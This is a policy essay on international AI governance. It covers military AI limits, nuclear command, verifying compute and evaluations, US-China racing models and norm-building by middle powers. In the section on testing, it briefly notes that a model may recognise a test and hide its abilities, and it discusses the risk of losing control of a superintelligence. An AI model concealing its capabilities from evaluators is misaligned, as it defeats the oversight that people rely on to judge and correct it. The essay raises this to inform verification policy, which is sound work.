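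These standards could take effect without Russia's agreement, which is their main advantage over anything the CCW might adopt. They would also influence a weapon's design before an army bought it. The difficulty is getting Washington to accept them, because American officials who see certification as a cause of delay have little reason to let allies add more certification.

After Anthropic refused to lift its contract restrictions for the Pentagon, the government banned the company's products, but American forces still used its Claude model during strikes on Iran. Ariga takes this as a sign that the Pentagon depends on private companies, and sees an opening for middle powers to work with those companies. The episode also shows how little control a supplier may have once its model is part of a military system, and a Dutch or Korean company would probably have even less.

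Ariga's plan would make military AI more reliable without necessarily forbidding any of it. An autonomous weapon that targeted people could pass every test and be fully documented. Ariga accepts this limitation because sweeping legal prohibitions are unlikely to win consensus. The allies could add a ban on such weapons to their purchasing standards, but they would first have to agree on one.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

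The nuclear red line has more support from the leading AI powers. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia joined neither statement.

These governments lose little by accepting this principle, because no president has an obvious reason to give up the decision to start a nuclear war. But an army may gain an advantage from a drone that can attack without waiting for its operator.

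But AI could influence a launch without making the decision. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a missile warning from an AI system that combines satellite images and radar signals. The president makes the final decision, so the state has kept the promise made in Lima, but a false warning could still lead the president to start a nuclear war. A stricter rule would limit AI in early warning, communications and the software that proposes responses, all of which nuclear states may want to improve.

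In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN resolution on the risks of AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications. The First Committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it (Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States), as did Argentina and Burundi. Three of those six had made the 2022 commitment. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it. The full General Assembly adopted it that December.

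The votes against suggest that nuclear states are unwilling to let others extend a promise of human control over the launch decision to the systems that inform it, not that Britain or France wants a machine to launch its missiles. On 24 November 2026, Guterres told the Security Council that integrating AI into nuclear command systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe" and that people alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Human control over the launch decision is probably the easiest military red line for the nuclear powers to put in a treaty, but it would leave much of the danger he described.

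### Why middle powers disagree

Austria is neutral and Mexico faces no likely invader, so neither gives up much by supporting a ban on autonomous weapons. Unlike South Korea and most NATO members, Mexico also does not rely on another country's nuclear weapons for protection, so its diplomats can more easily criticise nuclear command systems.

The Philippines has more at stake because it has a dangerous dispute with China in the South China Sea and depends on its alliance with the United States. Yet it supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and hosted a regional conference on them in Manila in 2023. It is unlikely to win an arms race with China, so it may be safer if both countries accept limits.

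India and Pakistan also show that facing an enemy does not by itself make a government oppose limits. Pakistan has long supported a ban, and told the Review Conference that the conference's decision would determine the convention's credibility. India voted against the 2023 resolution and abstained in 2024. It wants to keep the discussion in the CCW, where it has a veto. India also has a larger arms industry than Pakistan and must deter China, so it has more reason to expect an advantage from these weapons.

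Israel and Turkey develop and export armed drones, and a ban could reduce their sales and military options. Turkey abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but in September 2026 it was among the first states to sign the Call for Control of frontier AI. Estonia and Latvia, which also abstained in 2024, signed it too. None of the three builds frontier models, so the Call for Control mainly concerned other countries' companies. Governments can support limits on technology they buy much more easily than limits on weapons they make or expect to need.

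States near Russia became more cautious between the first two votes. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained in 2024, though none had abstained in the committee a year earlier. Russia jams the radio links between Ukrainian drones and their pilots, but a drone can still hit its target if software guides the final part of its flight. These governments fear that a treaty would restrain them but not Russia. Similar worries led Poland, Finland and the Baltic states to leave the landmine ban, although Finland did not abstain on autonomous weapons.

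South Korea stands between these groups. It faces North Korea with fewer young men to conscript, so machines that can guard the border are attractive. It has still helped to lead REAIM, and in 2023 it joined the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and Poland in proposing draft articles that would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate others. The proposal did not demand a new treaty.

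A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people might attract more of these states, because they could keep systems that attack tanks, missiles or other drones. Poland might accept such a ban if it mainly feared a Russian armoured invasion. Ukraine would find it harder to accept, because it also has to stop Russian infantry.

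## How would a breach be detected, and who could check?

Poland could safely accept a ban on autonomous weapons that target people only if it could tell whether Russia was complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, warns that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can see that others are keeping to them. Checking compliance, known as verification, is especially hard for autonomous weapons because the same drone may wait for a pilot's approval or attack without it, depending on software that an army can change quickly. Some limits on civilian AI would be easier to check.

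### Uses, abilities and training runs

Regulators usually discover a forbidden use of AI through the people it affects. For example, someone who finds their photograph in a face-search service can complain, and the regulator can then demand the company's database and its records of where the pictures came from. This works against companies that serve the public, but it works badly against a secret police force, whose targets may never learn that software picked them out and whose government controls the records. More than half of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues studied specify no means of detection.

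Accidents can also expose a breach. The Future Society reports that participants at the Athens Roundtable described incidents as "real-time sensors" that show whether an AI system is approaching or crossing a red line. But among the twenty jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU requires developers to report serious incidents, and that none requires anyone to report a near miss. None has a body that combines reports from different companies, so the same failure could occur in five models without any authority noticing the pattern.

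If a red line prohibits certain capabilities, evaluators can test a model for them before its release. They might ask it to break into a computer on an isolated network, or compare how well novices complete a laboratory task with and without its help.

A limit on development requires evidence about computing power, which is easier to observe because it depends on large, expensive equipment. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A company would then need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days to reach the limit. The chips and their cooling would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. Fewer of the newer chips would be needed, but a run of this size would still be difficult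 to hide from a government looking for it.

### Why passing a test proves little

Evaluators know that a model can break into the test network if it does so, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and time it was given. A customer may later connect the same model to better software, or use a hundred times as much computing power on one problem, and succeed. More test runs reduce statistical uncertainty only for the conditions the evaluators chose. Because a model may also recognise a test and hide what it can do, The Future Society warns that current monitoring tools may miss violations even of red lines that developers have accepted.

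Inspectors have had better instruments for checking nuclear weapons than they have for AI. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike from outside, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20, which carried three warheads, and not the SS-25, which carried one. American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can check such measurements against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Some researchers are trying to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations, but their methods don't yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

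A treaty therefore cannot guarantee that no model has a forbidden ability, but it can require a qualified team to search for that ability with a specified amount of effort, and to search again when better tools for using the model appear. Existing rules are rarely so precise. Schwab and colleagues found 21 provisions that call for safety testing, but most don't set a threshold or explain what would count as failing.

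### Which tools work now

| Tool | What it can reveal | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent model evaluation | Abilities that a model shows in tests | In use, mostly with the developer's consent |
| Complaints, records and incident reports | Forbidden uses and accidents | In use, but with large gaps in reporting duties |
| Whistleblower channels | Secret projects and ignored warnings | Usable now, though legal protection varies |
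| Chip registry | Who owns large numbers of AI chips, and where | Technically feasible, but no international registry exists |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Inspectors could count chips now; checking what the chips compute is still research |
| Hardware-based reporting | How someone has used a chip | Research |

A chip registry would record each advanced chip when it left the factory and again whenever it changed hands. Most of these chips come from a few factories in Taiwan and contain memory from South Korea, so middle powers could supply many of the production records. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers in a data centre with the registry and investigate any missing chips. Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to trace. Governments could also record what large computers do. At their 2024 meeting in Beijing, the IDAIS scientists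 called for immediate registration of models and training runs above set thresholds. Roundtable participants wanted companies that rent out computing power to keep logs of how customers use it.

Counting chips does not show how they are being used, because a company can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Engineers are working on devices called network taps, which would record the data passing between chips. A separate, secure group of computers would then check whether the recorded traffic matched the operator's declared work. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by nacicankaya, a participant in this work, describes growing interest in small demonstrations built from off-the-shelf components, but the teams were still deciding on their plans when it was written.

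With hardware-based reporting, a chip would produce a tamper-resistant record of its own use. If this worked, inspectors would need to visit less often and companies could keep more of their secrets. The approach has attracted little money. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of such designs and announced a further $2–10 million for similar mechanisms in 2025. The announced budget for Stargate, an AI data-centre project, is at least 35,000 times that total.

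The same report explains why ordinary computer security does not solve the problem. A company normally tries to keep out intruders and trusts its suppliers and staff, but a treaty inspector has to assume that a government may have organised the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user to deceive the inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that most of the proposed methods need years of research before anyone could use them, and warns that developers may learn to spread a training run over many smaller sites or achieve the same ability with less computing power. If a better method cut the requirement to a tenth, the run in the example above would need only 2,900 chips.

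Martin and Kelly are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can verify. Both views may be right, because they concern different tasks. An auditor with legal powers can check whether a known company has followed its testing procedures, but would find it much harder to prove that a hostile government has no secret project. Middle powers could therefore begin by auditing the few companies known to be at the frontier, while engineers develop stronger verification tools.

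Employees may know about a secret project that no instrument has detected, and the governments that signed the Paris declaration promised them confidential reporting channels. Reporting a breach is riskier in an authoritarian state, where an engineer may lose their freedom, than in California, where they may lose their job. Whistleblowers would therefore be more likely to expose American breaches than Chinese ones, so American negotiators would probably want other evidence as well.

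Limits on research are even harder to verify, since a scientist can develop a better training method with relatively few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Some of them would give middle powers a role, since the paper suggests that a technical body with staff from several signatory states could carry out the inspections.

### The nuclear test ban and the IAEA

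Disagreement over inspections has limited an arms treaty before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal, because these were the hardest to tell apart from earthquakes at a distance.

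Better measurement later made more agreement possible. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists ran a joint experiment on ways to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and both countries ratified that treaty two years later. The organisation set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 now has 187 member states and a network of more than 330 monitoring facilities, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Many of these facilities are in countries without nuclear weapons, including Australia, Norway and Kenya. The treaty has never entered into force, but the network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea conducted between 2006 and 2017. Every member can see the data, so a country like Kenya does not have to rely on American intelligence to learn of a test.

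No such network could monitor AI, because a training run does not send shock waves through the ground. Satellites can find large data centres, but someone has to go inside, or receive data from inside, to learn what the computers are doing. Monitoring AI is therefore closer to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors then measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools to see which might be adapted for AI.

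The IAEA's history also shows the danger of checking only what a state declares. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites regularly during the 1980s, but learned of its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider rights to look for undeclared activity. An AI inspectorate confined to registered data centres could also miss breaches at unregistered ones.

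The IAEA mainly checks that states without nuclear weapons don't acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited, voluntary inspections. An AI inspectorate would instead have to concentrate on the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse inspection.

Inspectors from middle powers might make this easier for both to accept. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, a team with experience in arms control, examines who carried out inspections under past treaties. AMC (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, reports that bilateral treaties used inspectors from the parties themselves 95 per cent of the time and inspectors from an international institution 4.9 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time. Governments cannot easily coordinate hundreds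 of mutual inspections, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

AMC calls this a strong precedent for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty. The precedent is weaker than that, because more than half of the multilateral cases operated without them. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments start by overseeing their own AI laboratories while preparing a multilateral institution. This would give the institution's future inspectors somewhere to learn the work, but until the institution existed, other countries would have to trust the American and Chinese governments' reports about their own companies.

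### Testers without power

Middle powers already have many of the people such an institution would need. Nine of the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are middle powers: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The United States is the tenth, and China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Paris signatories want the network to help make test results easier to compare between countries.

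Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and checks how well their safeguards work. But it has no statutory mandate and can test only the models that companies choose to submit. If it found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, it could publish a warning but not stop the release. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on its findings.

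Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also depend on developers' consent. Research cited in the same study found that their access was inconsistent and lasted days rather than weeks. This is a serious limitation, because a short search can miss problems and still produce a clean result. Of the 136 official provisions on evaluation in the study, 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves, while only 30 provide for an independent third party.

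Governments could fix much of this without a treaty. The AI Office has hired METR to help with its methods for assessing loss of control. This arrangement combines a specialist team's knowledge with a regulator's powers, and countries too small to build their own institute could copy it. Japan uses its purchasing power instead. Its rules require checks before a government office starts using a generative AI system and again after a major update. The rules bind only companies that sell to the government, but few large suppliers would want to lose that market.

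Middle powers could also host the tests. American and Chinese developers might bring their models to a secure building in a third country, where evaluators from several states could examine them. The developers would worry about theft, so the host would need a way to test a model without giving anyone a copy of its weights. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to work on this kind of problem, which suggests researchers take it seriously but have not solved it.

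Not every middle power would be an acceptable host for verification. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September, argues that Australia can provide the verification that AI agreements need. Australia has the technical institutions but, like South Korea, it is an American ally whose neutrality Beijing may doubt. Singapore might be easier for both Washington and Beijing to accept. Mixed teams would help too, especially if Chinese specialists helped design the methods from the start. Chinese and Western researchers have begun such work in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what the two countries could verify together.

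At a February 2026 workshop held by The Future Society at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), experts named three requirements for enforceable international red lines: agreement on thresholds, infrastructure for verification, and diplomatic coalition-building. Governments can work on all three at once. In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva formed a group of seismologists, who designed and tested a monitoring network two decades before governments concluded the full nuclear test ban. Middle powers could similarly run joint tests of frontier models to find out which thresholds evaluators can measure reliably before diplomats write them into a treaty.

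## Would the United States and China accept limits they did not write?

Even if middle powers find a threshold that evaluators can measure reliably, a treaty based on it will do little unless the United States and China accept it. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about when powerful states accept limits on themselves, and some of their theories give countries like Canada or Singapore more reason for hope than other theories do.

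### Rivalry, leadership and information

Realists start from the fact that no world government protects a state when another breaks its promises. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that a state considering a deal therefore asks which side will gain more from it. Joseph Grieco developed this idea of "relative gains" in 1988. If a cap on training runs made both leading AI powers safer but erased American companies' two-year lead, a realist in Washington might still oppose it, because China could turn its relative gain into military strength. A realist in Beijing might oppose a freeze that kept China behind. Both would also worry that the other country would cheat.

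One view is that great powers accept limits that preserve their position or mainly bind others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 fits this view well. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of it in 1967, and it let them keep their nuclear weapons while most other members promised never to acquire any.

Hegemonic stability theory holds that international order depends on one dominant state that benefits enough from that order to maintain it. It grew out of work by the economist Charles Kindleberger, who argued in 1973 that the Great Depression was so severe because Britain was no longer able to stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. The theory is discouraging for AI governance because the United States, the obvious candidate to lead, doesn't want to and could not force China to follow.

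Duncan Snidal replied in 1985 that this theory works only if states cannot act together without a dominant power, which its supporters had assumed but not shown. If a few states each gain enough from order, they can supply it together even if others contribute nothing. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed to their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, when neither dominated the other. A group that set limits on frontier AI would have to include both the United States and China, since either could build a forbidden system alone. Snidal also argued, in 1991, that states worry most about a rival gaining more than they do when only two rivals are involved, and worry less as more states of similar size take part. Middle powers can do little to reduce that worry while only two countries build frontier models.

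Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is the classic statement of institutionalism. Keohane accepted that states are selfish, but thought they often miss deals that would benefit them because they know too little about each other and because negotiating each deal from scratch takes so much time and effort. Institutions show who is complying, provide standard procedures and make governments risk their reputations if they break their commitments. A dominant state may help create an institution, but other states have reason to keep it going after that state declines.

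Keohane wrote mainly about rich market economies managing trade, money and oil. The United States and China have fewer interests in common, and concern for reputation is less likely to stop either from cheating if one successful breach could decide the contest between them. His theory still offers middle powers more than realism does, because they can supply information.

### Racing and restraint as a game

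Much of this disagreement is about how much a state would gain by racing while its rival held back. In the table, the United States and China each either race to build superintelligence or hold back. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to the United States, and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
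| **United States restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the United States thinks China will restrain itself with probability *p*. American restraint yields 4 if China also holds back and nothing if China races, so it is worth 4*p* on average. Racing yields 3 if China holds back and 2 if China races, so it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, so *p* must be at least two thirds. China faces the same calculation. This is a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, but each will race if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is below two thirds.

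If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for any probability. The United States would race even if it were certain that China would not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2 each, though each would get 4 if neither raced.

Better information can help even here. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret race half the time, early enough for the other state to start racing too. A state that cheats would get 5 half the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 3.5. The other state would get 0 or 2, an average of 1. Restraint is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is again better when *p* is more than two thirds. Inspectors who miss half of all breaches would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a trust dilemma, if both states let them in.

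### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They address people who want the United States to run a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had written that superintelligence would give its owners "a decisive military advantage". Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, and also assume that states understand the stakes and care above all about survival. They argue that if these assumptions hold, racing is extremely dangerous.

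An AI race between the United States and China could lead to war. If an American system could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. China might hold back if it did not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. China might also hold back if it did not know how far the project had got, but hiding something so large would take extraordinary secrecy. If China held back because it expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, so such a war could easily reach a middle power's territory.

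The race would be dangerous even without a war. A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it, and a sudden leap in ability would give them little time to learn how to control it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a frightened state may race anyway. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. It would stop if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent, so trustworthy evidence about China could change its decision without changing its values.

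The paper's choice of payoffs makes restraint look easy. It values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and restraint alone at 0. (The table fits a trust dilemma only if the first number in each cell is the column state's payoff, the reverse of the usual convention.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But the payoffs give almost no value to winning the race. Someone who expects the United States to win, and to control what it builds, would value racing alone far more, which could turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

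The game the two states are playing therefore depends on what their leaders believe about the dangers. The argument also applies only to a sudden military advantage. If AI strengthens a country gradually, through its economy, its rival is less likely to attack, but both sides also have less reason to fear the race itself.

### What inspectors reveal

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains why two states may refuse inspections even when both would benefit from a deal. Rivals waste money when they arm against each other, since they could often keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. To trust a deal to hold fewer weapons, each needs to see enough of the other's forces to rule out cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack. If inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would leave the other too exposed, the two states cannot agree.

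Their main case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors had to search widely to establish that Iraq had no banned weapons, but what they learned about its security services could also help governments that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence did exploit the inspections, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed targets that included the forces protecting Saddam.

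An inspector who could tell what a data centre was computing might also learn how an American company trains its models, or where an attack would do the most damage. The United States has more secrets to lose because its companies are ahead. China might not want to reveal how many advanced chips it has, or how it obtained them. In the game, mutual restraint is worth 4 and mutual racing is worth 2. If the loss of secrets and security from inspections reduced the value of restraint to the United States by more than 2, it would refuse a treaty even if it were certain that China would comply.

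Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This is doubtful in 2026, because the companies closest to building such a system sell their current models to ordinary businesses and use the same kinds of chips for research and for customers. An inspector would have to look inside commercial data centres, where the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is hard to avoid. Devices that confirm compliance without revealing anything else would help, but engineers have not finished them.

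### American limits, on American terms

The US government will restrict AI when it chooses, as it did when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June. It is much less willing to accept restrictions that might slow American companies. In May 2026, President Donald Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune (2026). The order he signed in June asks for a month's access to advanced models before their release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

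On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president and xAI founder Elon Musk. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company will set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. The accord adds that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it.

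The accord sets no limit on what anyone may build, and the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. But it came eight days after the Call for Control, in which Norway, Finland and other states asked developers to accept independent evaluation. The United States had not signed the Call, but it endorsed outside checks in a document of its own. Middle powers may therefore have more success drafting measures that American officials can present as American than asking those officials to join someone else's declaration.

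This would be harder with a prohibition. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. He said the race with China would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place", and explained his reluctance to cooperate with Beijing by asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" He seems to value racing ahead more than mutual restraint. If he means it, evidence that China would keep a promise will not persuade him to make one. He would have to believe that winning the race could still end badly for the United States.

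Some of the people who signed with him are more worried. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke that day of the technology's "very real risks". In 2024 he had called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", but Rugaber and colleagues report that by September 2026 he was one of the most outspoken advocates of slowing down. The day before the accord, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The companies may conclude that racing is too dangerous before their government does.

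### China's proposals

China speaks much more warmly about international governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussing an international institution within the UN framework. It also calls for AI to remain under human control and for all countries to have an equal right to develop it. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI on 18 November 2026.

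These proposals also serve China's interests. The 2023 initiative opposes technological monopolies, an implicit criticism of American chip controls. A Shanghai organisation would give Beijing influence over the rules and goodwill among countries that lack AI expertise. Many of those countries want help, so the proposals may attract support whatever China's motives.

China has been more cautious about specific commitments. It did not sign the Seoul statement on thresholds, and it was not on the early lists of signatories to the Call for Control and the Paris declaration. It may sincerely want limits but distrust texts written mostly by Western governments. Or it may support restraint in general because it expects the United States to refuse, which would leave China unbound as well. Middle powers could learn more by asking Beijing for something that doesn't depend on Washington, such as public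 reports of serious incidents at Chinese developers.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. The next session of the dialogue is due in November. The White House did not specify what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

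The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. But the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If they cannot settle on a name, they will find it much harder to agree on what counts as "substantial help" with a biological weapon.

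American officials also quickly set out limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more positive. On 10 November he said the two countries would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, to advance the dialogue.

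The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also attended that meeting, on 19 November. The three leaders issued a "peace declaration" and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, but announced no arms-control commitments, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology either. Trump and Xi are due to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Florida.

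So far the two countries have agreed to exchange information but not to limit what either may build. Keohane would consider this a sensible start, since a working alert channel would give each side some evidence about the other. A realist would point out that neither has given anything up. The channel will not be seriously tested until one government has to report something embarrassing.

### Waiting for a crisis

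Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules "may only become politically feasible in the event of a crisis". A crisis would make the harm of doing nothing too obvious to ignore. Suppose that, in the original game, an accident convinced both governments that they would each get 1 instead of 2 if both raced. Each would then restrain itself if it thought the other was at least 50 per cent likely to do so, down from two thirds.

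Governments have sometimes reached agreements quickly after a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and by the following August they had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents.

But a crisis can speed up a race. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, President Truman responded within months by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. Much depends on whether leaders blame the technology or their rival. The United States and China might agree to limits if an escaped AI agent shut down hospitals in both countries. But if a Chinese agent shut down American hospitals, Washington might suspect an attack and race harder, even if the cause was an accident. An alert channel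 that both sides trusted would be most useful in that case.

Countries can also reach agreements without a disaster. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, where neither had much use for them. Chatham House's claim is more convincing for limits that would require the leading AI powers to give something up, such as a profitable kind of model. The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 were a small example of such a crisis. By the end of September, the United States and China had agreed on their alert channel and 21 states had signed the Call for Control, but no country had introduced a ban.

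Anton Leicht argues that international governance meant to prevent such dangers will arrive too late. The talks on autonomous weapons support his argument. Diplomats began them in 2014 and now have until 2028 to produce a text of uncertain legal force. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a treaty that took fourteen years to negotiate would probably regulate systems no longer in use.

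Waiting for a crisis does not solve this problem, because governments would still need time to negotiate afterwards, and an engineered pathogen or an AI system beyond human control might not leave them any. Governments moved quickly after Chernobyl partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985, the year before. Middle powers could do similar work now by drafting a definition of a serious AI incident. The American and Chinese governments have not yet announced one for their own channel.

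## Can smaller states create a norm that great powers follow?

Realists and institutionalists mostly take a government's aims as given and ask how it will pursue them. Constructivists, another school of international relations, think shared ideas about proper conduct can change those aims. If constructivists are right, middle powers might lead the United States and China to see some kinds of AI as unacceptable, even without the power to stop either country from building them.

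### The norm life cycle

In 1998, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published the best-known account of how norms develop. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. In their model, a successful norm emerges, spreads in a "cascade" and is finally internalised, meaning that governments follow it without debate.

Norms emerge because people whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs campaign for them. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw the wounded left untended after the Battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protects wounded soldiers and medical staff. Campaigners like Dunant can rarely force a government to agree, so they have to persuade it, usually through an organisation that gives them access to officials and the press.

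Once enough states have accepted a norm, it reaches a tipping point. Other governments then adopt it even if few of their own citizens are asking for it, because they want foreign approval or don't want to be the exception. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely tips before a third of all states have adopted it, which would now mean about 65 countries. Which countries adopt it also matters, because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical states". A ban on landmines, for example, needs countries that make or use landmines. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela.

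Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. The one-third figure comes from a few norms that succeeded, so campaigners cannot use it to predict that the 65th signature will start a cascade.

### Taboos and local versions

Norms can restrain a great power that never agreed to them in a treaty. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald found that American officials held back partly because they expected people at home and abroad to be appalled. Fear of retaliation does not fully explain their restraint, because the United States also refrained against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, including Iraq in 1991. President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about this taboo in 1953 and wanted to get rid of it. Peace movements and non-nuclear states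 at the United Nations helped to maintain it.

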